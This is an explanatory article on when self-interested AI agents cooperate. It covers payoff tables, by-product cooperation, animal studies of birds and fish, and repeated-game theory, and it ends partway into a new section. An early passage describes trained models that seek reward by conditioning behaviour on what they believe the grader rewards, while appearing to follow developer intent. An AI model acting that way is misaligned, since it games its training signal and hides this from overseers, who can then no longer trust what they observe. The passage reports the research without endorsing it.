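# Cooperation among self-interested AI agents without costly commitment

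## When cooperating costs an agent something and when it does not

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Economists, biologists and political philosophers have long used it to explain why self-interested firms, animals and citizens do or don't cooperate. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, which today are mostly large language models that take actions over several steps for a person or an organisation. Some of these agents already trade and bargain with each other. How reliably one agent will help another depends largely on how much the helper loses by helping, minus what it gains in return.

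### What "self-interested" means for an AI agent

In *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham define a self-interested agent as one that has its own description of the states of the world it likes and acts on that description. In this game-theoretic sense, a self-interested agent need not be selfish or wish anyone harm. Its *payoff* is a number that measures how well an outcome fits its description.

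An agent that counts each unit of another's gain as half a unit of its own is still self-interested in this sense, because its payoffs already include the other's gain. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose *CoopEval* benchmark puts language models into games of this sort, treat a game as a real dilemma only if its payoffs capture everything the agent cares about.

It is usually clear enough whose interests are at stake with a person or a firm, but an AI agent's "own payoff" could mean the reward it received in training, the goal in its instructions, or whatever causes people to keep and copy it.

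Developers typically train agents by reinforcement learning, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes as a search through possible policies for one that maximises the expected sum of future rewards. The trained agent does not necessarily pursue reward. The reward may have measured something other than what the designers wanted (misspecification), or the agent may have learned an aim that matched the reward during training but departs from it elsewhere (misgeneralisation). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) treats reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model may do this on tasks that resemble its training environments but not in ordinary chat. A reward-seeking model also typically behaves like one that follows its developer's intent,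 so watching an agent cooperate does not reveal whether it is seeking reward or following that intent.

Instructions are easier to observe. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own total points, so the prompt defined the payoff. Outside the laboratory, an agent usually serves a client's interests. Rasmusson and Janson, writing about programs that bargain for people, argued that a software travel agent should not negotiate to raise the airlines' profits, and that people who can choose will choose agents that look after them. Such an agent may have no wants of its own and still act in a self-interested way towards the agent it bargains with.

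Selection can favour behaviour that lowers an individual agent's average score. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most salient selection pressure on today's systems is the training process, but developers and users also discard and replace agents according to how they perform after release. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a "lineage" (the deployed copies of a model, or its successive versions) in which all the copies face the same situation at once. Suppose people reward one action on seven days in ten and a different action on the other three. A single copy does best on average by always taking the more popular action. But if every copy does this, the lineage leaves no successors the first time people reward the other action, so selection for long-run growth favours some variation in behaviour within the lineage.

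These payoffs can differ even in ordinary work. Suppose a purchasing agent was trained by graders who liked helpful, complete answers, its current user wants the lowest price, and its vendor keeps whichever version retains subscribers. Helping a supplier fix a delivery problem might please the graders, waste the user's money and leave subscriptions unchanged. The arithmetic below works for any of these payoffs, but a conclusion about one may not hold for another.

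### One table of payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the Rand Corporation, usually get the credit for discovering the *prisoner's dilemma*, in 1950. The well-known story about two prisoners and a prosecutor came from the mathematician Albert Tucker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) also has a less grim version. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand over a cap or keep it. Say that a person's present cap is worth 1 to them and the other cap is worth 2. If handing over the cap is *cooperating* and keeping it is *defecting*, the payoffs are these, with the row agent's number first:

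| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tewolde and colleagues use the same numbers. An agent that cooperates gives up 1, and the other agent gains 2. For example, a software agent might use one unit of its computing budget to clean up a file, which saves another agent two units.

If the other agent cooperates, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3. If the other agent defects, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1. Defecting yields 1 more in both cases, which makes it a *dominant strategy*, meaning it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the others do (here it does strictly better). Each agent can reach this conclusion from its own payoffs, without knowing the other's character or payoffs.

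Two agents who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Their mutual defection is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. It is the only equilibrium in the table. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. In a *social dilemma* like this one, each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

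The lone defector who collects 3 is *free-riding*, because it enjoys a good that someone else provided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes the problem from the act. When both agents defect, neither is free-riding, since there is no good to enjoy, but the same incentive kept the good from being produced.

### Adding a direct return

So far the cooperator has got nothing back from its own act. Often it does. An agent that repairs a piece of shared software will use the repaired version itself. Call this direct return *r*, and suppose for now that it arrives whatever the other agent does. The *net private cost* of helping is then 1 − *r*. Defecting still pays 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and cooperating now pays 2 + *r* or *r*:

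| Direct return *r* | Net private cost | Cooperating pays, if the other cooperates | Cooperating pays, if the other defects | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Defect |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Defect |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Neither |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Cooperate |

The game remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as cooperating has a net private cost, however small. In the three-player public goods game in *CoopEval*, for example, each player can put one unit into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally among all three players, whether or not they contributed. A contributor gets back 0.5 of its own unit, so contributing has a net private cost of 0.5 and defection is still dominant, even though each player would end up with 1.5 units if all three contributed, compared with 1 if none did.

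When the net private cost of helping is exactly zero, a self-interested agent has no reason either to help or to refuse. All four combinations of choices are then equilibria, because no agent can gain by switching from any of them. Anything outside the payoff table could determine what the agent does, such as a habit left over from training, a word in the prompt, or a small uncounted cost.

When the cost of cooperating is below zero, cooperating is the dominant strategy. This is *by-product cooperation*, behaviour that helps another but that the actor would choose anyway because it benefits from it. Biologists speak of by-product mutualism, and game theorists call the resulting game a harmony game. *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* notes that such a game contains no dilemma, since cooperation is "trivially favoured".

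This kind of help is no less valuable to the recipient. In *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, Requejo-Martínez (2013) separates how cooperative an act is, which depends on its effect on the other party, from how selfish it is, which depends on its effect on the actor. An act can be both highly cooperative and highly selfish. With *r* at 1.5, the helper gains 0.5 and the other agent gains 2, so most of the benefit still goes to the recipient.

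However, the formula 1 − *r* does not include the recipient's benefit of 2, so the agent would act the same way if its act gave the other agent 200, gave it nothing, or harmed it. By-product cooperation is dependable only as long as what serves the actor's interest also benefits the other agent.

Whether help is free depends partly on the period over which costs and returns are counted. Biologists argued for years over whether an animal that helps now and receives help later is an altruist. Requejo-Martínez attributes the disagreement to different time frames, because behaviour that is a sacrifice over one encounter can be an investment over a lifetime. Here, net private cost means the cost of helping minus whatever the act itself returns to the helper. It excludes later repayment by others, so help that depends on such repayment is *costly cooperation*.

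Whether cooperating leaves an agent worse off also depends on how its payoff is defined. Forwarding a document doesn't lower the payoff if the agent's instructions define it only by whether its own task succeeds. Forwarding may lower it if training penalised every extra step.

### When the return needs both agents

Returns do not always arrive regardless of what the other agent does. Two agents writing the two halves of a program may each get a working product only if both halves exist. Suppose, then, that *r* reaches a cooperator only when both cooperate. A lone cooperator is back to 0, and mutual cooperation pays 2 + *r*. If *r* is less than 1, a defector's 3 is still the better reply to a cooperator and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If *r* is more than 1, the game changes. With *r* at 1.5:

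| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3.5, 3.5 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *stag hunt*, named after a fable that comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the basic fable, the hare hunter's catch does not depend on what the other does. Here, a defector gets 3 if it defects alone and 1 if everyone defects. The book *The Stag Hunt* also calls this variation a stag hunt, because it has the same tension between risk and mutual benefit.

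In this game, an agent that defects on a cooperating partner gets 3 instead of 3.5, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to cooperating alone gets 0 instead of 1. The obstacle to the better outcome is doubt about the other agent. If an agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability *p*, and *r* is the joint return, its expected payoff is *p*(2 + *r*) from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from defecting. Cooperating is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/*r*. This threshold is two-thirds at a joint return of 1.5 and one quarter at a return of 4.

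An agent that doesn't know what its partner will do might treat the partner's two options as equally likely. It should then defect whenever *r* is below 2, the range in which game theorists call defection the "risk-dominant" equilibrium. A more cautious agent that considers only the worst outcome of each choice would defect at any value of *r*, because cooperating risks a payoff of 0 and defecting guarantees at least 1. A partner's promise to cooperate is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that intends to defect also does better if the other cooperates (3 against 1) and so has a reason to make the same promise.

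Requejo-Martínez shows that if each act has a fixed effect on the actor and a fixed effect on the recipient, and these effects add up, the game is either a prisoner's dilemma or a harmony game, switching where the net effect on the actor is zero. A stag hunt with something at stake requires a joint return, one that depends on what both agents do. Classifying a joint project therefore requires knowing what a contribution yields when the partner fails to deliver, as well as what the contributor gives up and what the contribution yields on average.

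### Doing without costly commitment

An obvious remedy is for agents to bind themselves. A *commitment* binds an agent's future action, by contract, deposit, published code or delegation, so that cheating is either impossible or penalized. The standard analysis of the prisoner's dilemma assumes that players can't make commitments. Game theorists call a game "non-cooperative" when the players have no way to make binding agreements, however friendly they are.

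Binding only one agent does not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If one agent irrevocably commits to cooperating, the other gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it defects. Tewolde and colleagues exclude one-sided commitment from their list of workable mechanisms for this reason, along with non-binding talk before the game. In the stag hunt, however, one-sided commitment is enough. An agent that knows its partner must cooperate gets 3.5 by cooperating and 3 by not cooperating, so it cooperates without having bound itself. The kind of game therefore determines whether binding is necessary and, if so, how much.

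"Cooperation without costly commitment" can mean that helping costs the helper nothing, so there is no temptation for a commitment to remove. It can also mean that helping is costly but the agents can sustain it without an expensive binding device. Repeated play is the standard example of this second meaning. Tewolde and colleagues point out that it does not rely on any commitments, whereas mediators and payment contracts do. Evidence that agents help when helping is free does not show that they will keep helping when it is costly. A mechanism that sustains costly help may also be unnecessary where help is free.

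There are four main views on when self-interested agents will cooperate. The first is that dependable cooperation is mostly a by-product of self-interest, so it is safest to rely on help that benefits the helper anyway. The second is that repeated dealings make costly help worthwhile, because an agent that defects today loses the help it would have received later. The third, which Thomas Hobbes anticipated in his argument for a sovereign who punishes, is that well-designed rules can remove the gain from cheating. The fourth, more sceptical view is that an agent that cooperates only for its own benefit cannot be trusted once it would gain more by cheating, like David Hume's "sensible knave", who is honest as a general policy but takes advantage of the exceptions.

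## The view that most reliable cooperation is a by-product of self-interest

Biologists arrived at this view while trying to explain why unrelated animals help each other. Through the 1970s they relied mainly on two explanations. An animal might help its relatives, which carry many of the same genes, or it might help another animal that would later return the help. Connor (1995), in *The Benefits of Mutualism*, notes that biologists rarely applied either explanation to cooperation between species. Different species are not kin, and returning help seemed to require remembering who had given it, which seemed unlikely in a plant or a caterpillar. Yet species do cooperate. For example, the caterpillars of one Australian butterfly cannot survive without ants that fight off wasps and other predators, and the ants feed on a rich secretion from the caterpillars.

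A third explanation is that cooperation can be a by-product of self-interest, which requires neither kinship nor memory. In 1975 the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard described mutualism maintained by "ordinary selfish behaviour incidentally benefiting neighbours", and Jerram Brown later named it by-product mutualism. A bird that joins a flock lowers both its own risk from predators and its neighbours' risk. It would join whether or not the neighbours gained, so they don't have to trust it.

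### By-product, invested and purloined benefits

Connor classifies the benefits that one organism gets from another by how they come about. *By-product benefits* come from something the other organism does for itself, without giving up anything extra. His classic case is cormorants that drive fish together. Each bird is hunting for its own meal, but it catches more because the others are hunting alongside it.

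*Invested benefits* come from an act in which the actor gives something up but tends to get more back. Hornbills and dwarf mongooses, which forage together, show how these differ from by-products. Each species gets by-product benefits from the other, since the hornbills eat prey that the mongooses disturb, and the mongooses benefit when the hornbills react to predators that threaten both. But the hornbills also warn of birds of prey that hunt mongooses and not hornbills, while they ignore those that hunt neither. Connor counts the extra warnings as an investment in the mongooses.

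*Purloined benefits* are those the recipient takes for itself, as parasites and predators do. The victim can still gain overall. Cowbirds lay their eggs in the nests of oropendolas, another group of birds, and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. The cowbird chicks eat botfly larvae off the host's own chicks. Where botflies are a serious threat, the hosts benefit from this arrangement and tolerate the cowbird eggs. Few botflies attack nests built close to certain wasps and bees, and hosts there discriminate against cowbird eggs, even ones that resemble their own.

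The distinction matters because each kind of benefit can fail differently. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, a review of how microbes form lasting partnerships, point out that by-product benefits involve no conflict of interest, since the giver gives up nothing to help the partner. Invested benefits are vulnerable to cheating, because a recipient that returns nothing does better than one that reciprocates. Purloined benefits depend on the taker's ability to extract them.

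Help can also change from one kind to another over time. Connor suggests that ants may first have protected acacia trees by eating the insects on them, and that the trees then evolved food and housing for the ants. Today the ants throw insects off the tree without eating them, so their protection is no longer a by-product of feeding. Someone who saw only that the ants protect the tree could not tell which stage the partnership had reached.

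### Investing in what a partner does anyway

In 1986 Connor introduced the term *pseudo-reciprocity* for an investment in which one animal helps another because this makes the other more likely to do something that benefits itself directly and the helper incidentally. For example, cliff swallows that find a swarm of insects give a call that attracts other swallows, whose feeding may help the caller keep track of the swarm and eat for longer. Some biologists class such calls as by-product mutualism. Connor disagrees, because calling is not ordinary feeding behaviour and the caller benefits only through what the listeners then do.

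Suppose that a helper gives up *c* to help a partner, that the partner's ordinary behaviour produces a by-product worth *y* to the helper, and that the help raises the probability of that behaviour by *q*. The helper gains on average when *qy* is greater than *c*, regardless of the partner's memory, gratitude or honesty. For example, if the helper gives up 1 and the by-product is worth 3, the helper gains on average when *q* is greater than 1/3.

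The helper's act is still costly cooperation, since it returns nothing until the partner has acted. Under pseudo-reciprocity, the partner benefits directly from the act that returns the favour, whereas under reciprocity it must give something up and would be better off that day if it didn't. A swallow could cheat the caller only by not eating, and a caller that stopped calling would only deprive itself of company at the swarm.

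This is why Connor writes that neither party can cheat, and why policing becomes secondary. The same applies to an agent that directly gains more than it loses by helping, since a threat to punish refusal would only give it a second reason to help.

Connor does allow for one form of dishonesty. The partner may have a reason to overstate how much investment it needs from the helper, though it has no reason to withhold the return.

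### The blue jay experiments

Some of the most direct experimental support comes from captive blue jays. In 1995, Clements and Stephens had pairs of jays choose repeatedly between cooperating and defecting, either in a prisoner's dilemma or in a game where cooperating brought a bird more reward whatever its partner did. According to *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara's 2023 review of fifty years of the field, the jays learned to cooperate in the second game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, even though repeated play gave them an opportunity to reward cooperation and punish defection.

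Stevens and Stephens (2004), in *The economic basis of cooperation*, followed this up with four pairs of jays and an apparatus that could vary what a bird gave up by helping separately from the benefit of helping. The two birds in a pair sat on either side of a transparent partition, and each chose between two perches. Landing on a perch sent food pellets to the bird's own cup, to its partner's cup, or into a bin that neither could reach. In the prisoner's dilemma treatment, a bird could keep two pellets or send three to its partner. Each bird got three pellets if both cooperated and two if both defected, while a lone defector got five and its partner got none. In a "defect only" treatment, a bird could keep two pellets or send two. In an "opponent control" treatment, it could send three pellets or waste them, but could not feed itself.

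The jays got all their food from the trials, and each treatment lasted 1,700 trials, or about 11 days. Before each treatment, the experimenters trained the birds to use the "cooperate" perch by giving them three pellets for landing on it, until both birds chose it on at least 75% of trials for three days in a row. Each landing fed only the bird that landed, so the training did not test helping. Each treatment therefore began with a high level of cooperation, and the experimenters observed whether it lasted.

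| Treatment | Pellets the bird gives up by cooperating | Pellets its partner gains | Trials on which both cooperated, last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect only | 2 | 2 | 6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 3 | 5% |
| Opponent control | 0 | 3 | 54% |

Two birds choosing at random would both cooperate on 25% of trials. Raising the partner's gain from two pellets to three had no detectable effect on the jays, but removing the cost had a large effect. Their sequences of choices did not look like reciprocity either, since a bird tended to repeat its previous choice whatever its partner had done.

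The 1995 result is better evidence for by-product cooperation than the 54% figure, because cooperating in the 1995 experiment gave the cooperator a higher payoff than not cooperating. In the treatment that produced the 54% figure, cooperating neither lowered the bird's own payoff nor directly raised it, so a habit left over from training could account for some of the cooperation. The level of cooperation was also unstable.

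In contrast, *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stephens, McLinn and Stevens, 2002) reports that jays cooperated at a high and stable rate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when their partner played *tit for tat* and rewards accumulated over several rounds. The partner was a trained stooge that copied the jay's previous choice, and the accumulation weakened the jay's preference for immediate food. The jays could therefore keep giving up an immediate gain to cooperate when both the partner reliably answered in kind and they had less reason to be impatient. The earlier failures may be better evidence of how heavily jays discount the future than of how cooperation works in general.

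### How rare reciprocity is in nature

Laboratory games put birds in an odd situation, so evidence from the wild matters more to this view. Leimar and McNamara define reciprocity strictly, as an ongoing exchange in which each partner could gain immediately by cheating and withholds help from a partner that cheats. They cite a review of animal societies by the zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock, who concluded that firm evidence of reciprocity is rare and that mutualism, pseudo-reciprocity and coercion are more important.

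Several famous examples of reciprocity have become doubtful in the same way. When sticklebacks approached a predator in pairs, researchers interpreted their behaviour as tit for tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but others have since questioned whether the fish faced those payoffs. Robert Trivers's 1971 article, which launched the theory of reciprocal altruism, contains no strict case of it in non-human animals. One of his examples was a grouper that lets a smaller fish clean it and then does not eat the cleaner. The grouper may need cleaning again, so sparing the cleaner is an investment in its own future, and the cleaner benefits from cleaning because that is how it feeds. Leimar and McNamara count this as pseudo-reciprocity.

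Part of the disagreement is about what "reciprocity" means. Carter (2014), in *The reciprocity controversy*, argues that reciprocity seems rare mainly because researchers narrowed its meaning until it resembled tit for tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that the original, broader idea has good support. Even if strict reciprocity is as rare as Clutton-Brock found, by-products may not explain most other cooperation. His list also includes coercion, and an animal that helps because another will otherwise attack it is not producing a by-product of its ordinary behaviour.

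### Choosing partners

An animal with a disappointing partner can try to change the partner's behaviour or leave. Lin and Bates (2022), in *Free to choose*, call these partner control and partner choice, and they give tit for tat as an example of control. Partner choice suits the by-product view because the chooser only has to act in its own interest by leaving for a better offer.

Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein developed this idea into the theory of *biological markets*, in which one class of traders makes offers and another chooses among them. For example, plants offer food to ants. The choosers may benefit the other traders in return through by-products, such as the protection a plant gets when ants forage on it. The exchange resembles pseudo-reciprocity with competition added. A plant that offers little may lose its ants to a neighbour, even if no ant intends to punish it.

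Cleaner fish are the best-studied case, and they also show when self-interest is not enough to sustain cooperation. Cleaners eat parasites off larger fish, known as clients, which benefits both. But their interests conflict when it comes to the mucus on the client's skin, which cleaners prefer to parasites and which the client is harmed by losing. When a cleaner bites off mucus, the client responds by leaving, which is partner choice, or by chasing the cleaner, which is closer to punishment.

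Freedom to switch partners does not always help the honest. In some models, cheats do better when partners can separate, because a cheat can exploit one partner and move on to the next. Better detection of cheats can counteract this, as can a drawback to switching. The comparison with human markets also has limits. Leimar and McNamara report that a field experiment did not confirm the prediction, from simple economic reasoning, that cleaners should give worse service when demand for cleaning rises. A model that included details of how cleaners search for parasites predicted that service could get better or worse.

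### When the interests of the parties move apart

The most serious difficulty for the by-product view is that cheating occurs regularly in many mutualisms, as Leimar and McNamara acknowledge, and the partners have various ways to counteract and punish it. A defender can reply that these are the mutualisms in which somebody invests, and that by-products remain safe from cheating. That is true almost by definition, but it narrows the view to the part of each partnership in which nobody is tempted to cheat.

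By-product benefits are safe from cheating, but they can stop. Zachar and Boza describe them as dependent on context, because the giver's behaviour evolved for reasons unrelated to the recipient. For example, the oropendolas' gain from cowbird chicks disappears wherever something else keeps the botflies away. Recipients can also become dependent on the benefit. Connor reports that acacias guarded by ants have lost the chemical defences that related, unguarded species still carry, so an acacia whose ants left would be worse off than a tree of an unguarded species.

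Little and Currie (2009), in *Parasites may help stabilize cooperative relationships*, examined a partnership in which a parasite may keep the partners' interests aligned. Some ants grow fungus for food, and a specialised parasite attacks their gardens. To simulate cheating by the ants, the researchers replaced two of the four workers in a small colony with males, which feed on the garden but do not tend it. To simulate cheating by the fungus, they used a second ant species and removed the nutritious swellings that the fungus grows for the ants. They infected only some of the colonies with the parasite. After 72 hours, colonies with both cheating and infection had lost significantly more of their garden than colonies with only one of the two.

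Little and Currie then ran a simulated prisoner's dilemma in which parasites eliminate the gain from cheating. The simulation started with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. Defectors took over when there were no parasites, but cooperation became stable once the infection rate reached 51%. The experiment did not test the simulation's assumption about cheating, because it measured damage to the garden and not whether an ant or fungus that cheated of its own accord would still benefit. If the account is right, curing the disease could restore the incentive to cheat.

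### Starlings that help both ways

The strongest recent evidence that by-products of self-interest don't fully explain cooperation comes from superb starlings in Kenya. Non-breeding starlings help to feed other birds' chicks and guard their nests. In *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025) analysed 20 years of observations covering 40 breeding seasons, 410 nests and 563 helpers.

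By-product benefits explain part of the helping observed in starlings. Starlings in larger groups survive better and raise more young, so a helper gains from adding almost any chick to the group. The clearest evidence comes from females that stay in the group where they were born. They never became breeders there, so no one could return the help at their own nests. Yet 55% of their recorded helping went to non-relatives, which neither kinship nor reciprocity explains very well.

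However, the starlings favoured some unrelated breeders over others, which a benefit from group size would not lead them to do. Many also alternated between breeding and helping over their lives, so they could return help. Of 528 pairs in which the researchers could have observed help going both ways, 142 reciprocated, with an average of 272 days between giving and receiving help. After the researchers allowed for kinship, the rate of helping was 169% higher in reciprocating pairs than in other pairs.

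Most studies could not have detected reciprocity, which matters for the claim that it is rare. Earl and colleagues needed only 3 breeding seasons of data to see that starlings favour kin, but at least 27 to detect reciprocal helping, so an analysis after 10 years would have missed it.

The study does not show that the birds police each other, because it mainly measured whether help had gone both ways at any time, not whether a starling withdrew help from a partner that had failed to return it. Earl and colleagues accept that their observations also can't separate reciprocity from every possible by-product, and they propose experiments with recorded calls to do so. They think the two usually occur together. A bird may benefit from a partner's survival because of by-products, and also gain by drifting towards the partners that help it most. The blog post *New paper* (2023) similarly compares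 "reciprocity versus pseudo-reciprocity" to "nature versus nurture", in which both factors are almost always present.

Earl and colleagues add that reciprocity could only have evolved from one-way helping that already existed for another reason, either kinship or by-products. That fits a more modest version of the view, in which cooperation often starts with by-product benefits and other mechanisms then extend it.

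### What the view predicts for artificial agents

None of these studies involved an artificial agent, so any conclusion about AI from them is an analogy. The reasoning about payoffs still applies, and it does not depend on the recipient's need. A coding agent will repair a shared software library without supervision if its own task depends on the repair. If its operator moves the task to a different library, the agent will stop making repairs, even though everyone else needs them as much as before.

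An agent could use pseudo-reciprocity to get more out of another agent without a contract. For example, it could supply cleaner data to an agent whose routine reports it relies on, since that agent will produce the reports anyway and better data will improve them. Where partner choice is possible, an agent may need to monitor its suppliers less because it can replace them, unless a bad supplier can find new customers as quickly as it loses old ones.

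The analogy is weakest on how long interests stay aligned. Evolution gave cormorants a lasting desire for fish, but an operator can change an AI agent's objective with a single instruction, so by-product cooperation between such agents could end much more abruptly than it does between animals. The jays' impatience may not carry over either, because those experiments did not test how a language model weighs a later reward against an immediate one. Direct evidence would have to come from experiments that give AI agents the same opportunity to help while varying how much they give up by helping, as Stevens and Stephens did with pellets.

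## The view that repeated dealings make costly help worthwhile

Two agents that expect to deal with each other again have a reason to help even when helping leaves the helper worse off, because an agent that cheats now may lose its partner's help later. By-products of self-interest cannot account for this kind of help. The agents need no contract, deposit or other binding device. Each only has to notice what the other did and respond to it.

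### What a future round is worth

Suppose two agents play the original game, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. After each round, they play another with probability δ. Both follow a rule called *grim trigger*, which is to cooperate until the other agent defects and then defect in every later round.

An agent that keeps cooperating expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects at once gets 3 now and 1 in each later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ) in expectation. Cooperating is at least as good when

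2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so cooperation holds if δ is at least 1/2. When δ is 0.8, the agents play five rounds on average, and cooperating yields 10 while defecting at once yields 7. When δ is 0.4, cooperating yields about 3.3 and defecting about 3.7. Postponing the defection doesn't change the answer, because an agent faces the same comparison in every round it reaches.

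The threat is believable because the punisher has no better option. Once each agent expects the other to defect from then on, defecting yields 1 per round, compared with 0 for cooperating.

An agent may also care less about later payoffs than about immediate ones. If it values a point in the next round at 0.9 of a point now, and the chance of another round is 0.8, its effective δ is 0.72. Both agents' δ must reach the threshold. If one agent has a δ of 0.4, it will defect however patient its partner is.

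The threshold falls if the helper recovers part of the cost of helping. With a direct return of *r*, mutual cooperation yields 2 + *r*, and the same calculation gives a threshold of (1 − *r*)/2, which is half the net private cost. An agent that gets back 0.5 therefore needs only a 1/4 chance of another round. By-product benefits reduce the temptation to cheat, and repeated dealings may then be enough to outweigh what remains.

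### Why repetition allows almost any outcome

Game theorists call the main general result about repeated games the *folk theorem*, because many of them knew it before anyone published it. Suppose the agents are patient enough and another round is always likely enough. Then almost any pair of average payoffs can be an equilibrium outcome, as long as some mixture of the table's outcomes produces it and each agent gets more than it could guarantee itself. In this table, an agent can guarantee itself 1 per round by always defecting.

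That range includes some very unequal arrangements. Suppose one agent always cooperates and the other defects every fourth round. If either departs from this pattern, the other will defect forever. The first agent averages 1.5 per round and the second 2.25. At a δ of 0.8, even the exploited agent does best to keep cooperating. In its worst round, when it knows that its partner is about to defect, cooperating is worth about 6.6 and defecting is worth 5.

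Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, because an agent that cooperates with a partner who always defects gets 0 instead of 1 in that round and gains nothing later. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* that the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many equilibria, including this one. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, describe repeated-game theory as "an existence theory, not a selection theory". The theory identifies the outcomes that agents could sustain but doesn't predict which one they will reach.

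The difficulty is easiest to see if each agent chooses one rule for the whole relationship. At a δ of 0.8, the expected totals are these:

| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Use grim trigger** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **Always defect** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

The repeated game is a stag hunt. Repetition removes the temptation to cheat a cooperative partner, but an agent may still not know whether its partner will cooperate. At a δ of 0.8, it should use grim trigger if it thinks there is at least a 1/4 chance that its partner does the same. In general the required probability is (1 − δ)/δ, which rises to 2/3 at a δ of 0.6 and to 1 at a δ of 1/2. Cooperation therefore becomes possible at a δ of 1/2, but an agent with any doubt about its partner needs a higher δ.

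### Last rounds and mistakes

The calculation assumes that neither agent knows which round will be the last. If both know they will play exactly ten rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth, because there is no later cooperation to lose. Since both will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. A software agent may know roughly when a relationship will end, for example from a contract's expiry date or a nearly exhausted budget.

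Mistakes are a separate problem because, under grim trigger, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. If each agent defects by accident in one round out of twenty, the first accident comes in about the tenth round on average.

Tit for tat, the copying strategy that the jays' trained partner played, is more forgiving. It starts by cooperating, and with the payoffs in this table it deters cheating at the same threshold, a δ of 1/2. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, and they take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts them. During that time, each averages 1.5 per round instead of 2.

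A self-interested agent also would not always want to carry out tit for tat's threat to retaliate. Suppose its partner has just defected by accident and will return to tit for tat. Retaliating would start the alternating sequence, while ignoring the mistake would restore mutual cooperation. At a δ of 0.8, the alternating sequence is worth about 8.3 to the agent, and mutual cooperation is worth 10. A partner who foresees this has less reason to fear retaliation.

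One remedy is to retaliate only some of the time. With the payoffs in this table, a defector gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round if its partner retaliates, so retaliation deters defection only if δ times the chance of retaliation is at least 1/2. At a δ of 0.8, that chance must be at least 5/8, so an agent can forgive up to three defections in eight. Poor monitoring also lowers the chance of retaliation. If an agent cannot tell whether a late delivery was deliberate and so overlooks half of all deliberate ones, its partner gains by cheating even at a δ of 0.8.

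### Reputation and the problem of justified refusals

An agent that rarely meets the same partner twice can still lose future help if others find out that it cheated. Biologists call this *indirect reciprocity*. The calculation is the same as for repeated partners, except that the chance of another round is multiplied by the chance that the next partner knows the agent's record. If there is a 0.8 chance of another round but only half of new partners see the record, the effective δ is 0.4, and cheating is again the better choice.

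The simplest rule is to help any agent that helped its last partner and refuse any that did not, but an agent can lose by enforcing it. Suppose agent B cheated agent C, and agent A now meets B. Refusing to help saves A 1. But A's next partner sees only that A refused somebody, and so refuses A. A then loses 2 with a probability of 0.8, an expected loss of 1.6, so A does better by helping B. If every agent reasons this way, nobody punishes cheats, and a bad record no longer deters cheating.

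The rule can be repaired only if A's next partner knows whom A refused. If A refused a known cheat, the refusal can count as justified and leave A's reputation intact. But if A refused B because B had refused C, whether B deserved it depends on whether C was a cheat. Following this chain back through every past encounter would take a great deal of information.

A community can shorten the chain of past encounters that observers must trace by giving each agent a single label, good or bad, and updating it after every encounter. This works only if observers agree on the labels. If two observers disagree about whether agent B is good, they will judge agent A's refusal to help B in opposite ways and then disagree about A's label too.

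A further difficulty is that an operator could relaunch a software agent with a bad record under a new name. If other agents respond by refusing to help newcomers until they have proved themselves, honest newcomers are also harmed by the cheating. Tewolde and colleagues test language models under both repetition and reputation, but the theory doesn't depend on what kind of agent keeps the record.

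### Why independent learners end up defecting

The arguments so far concern agents that already have a rule and can work out its consequences. Artificial agents often learn their rules by trial and error and may never find the ones that would sustain cooperation.

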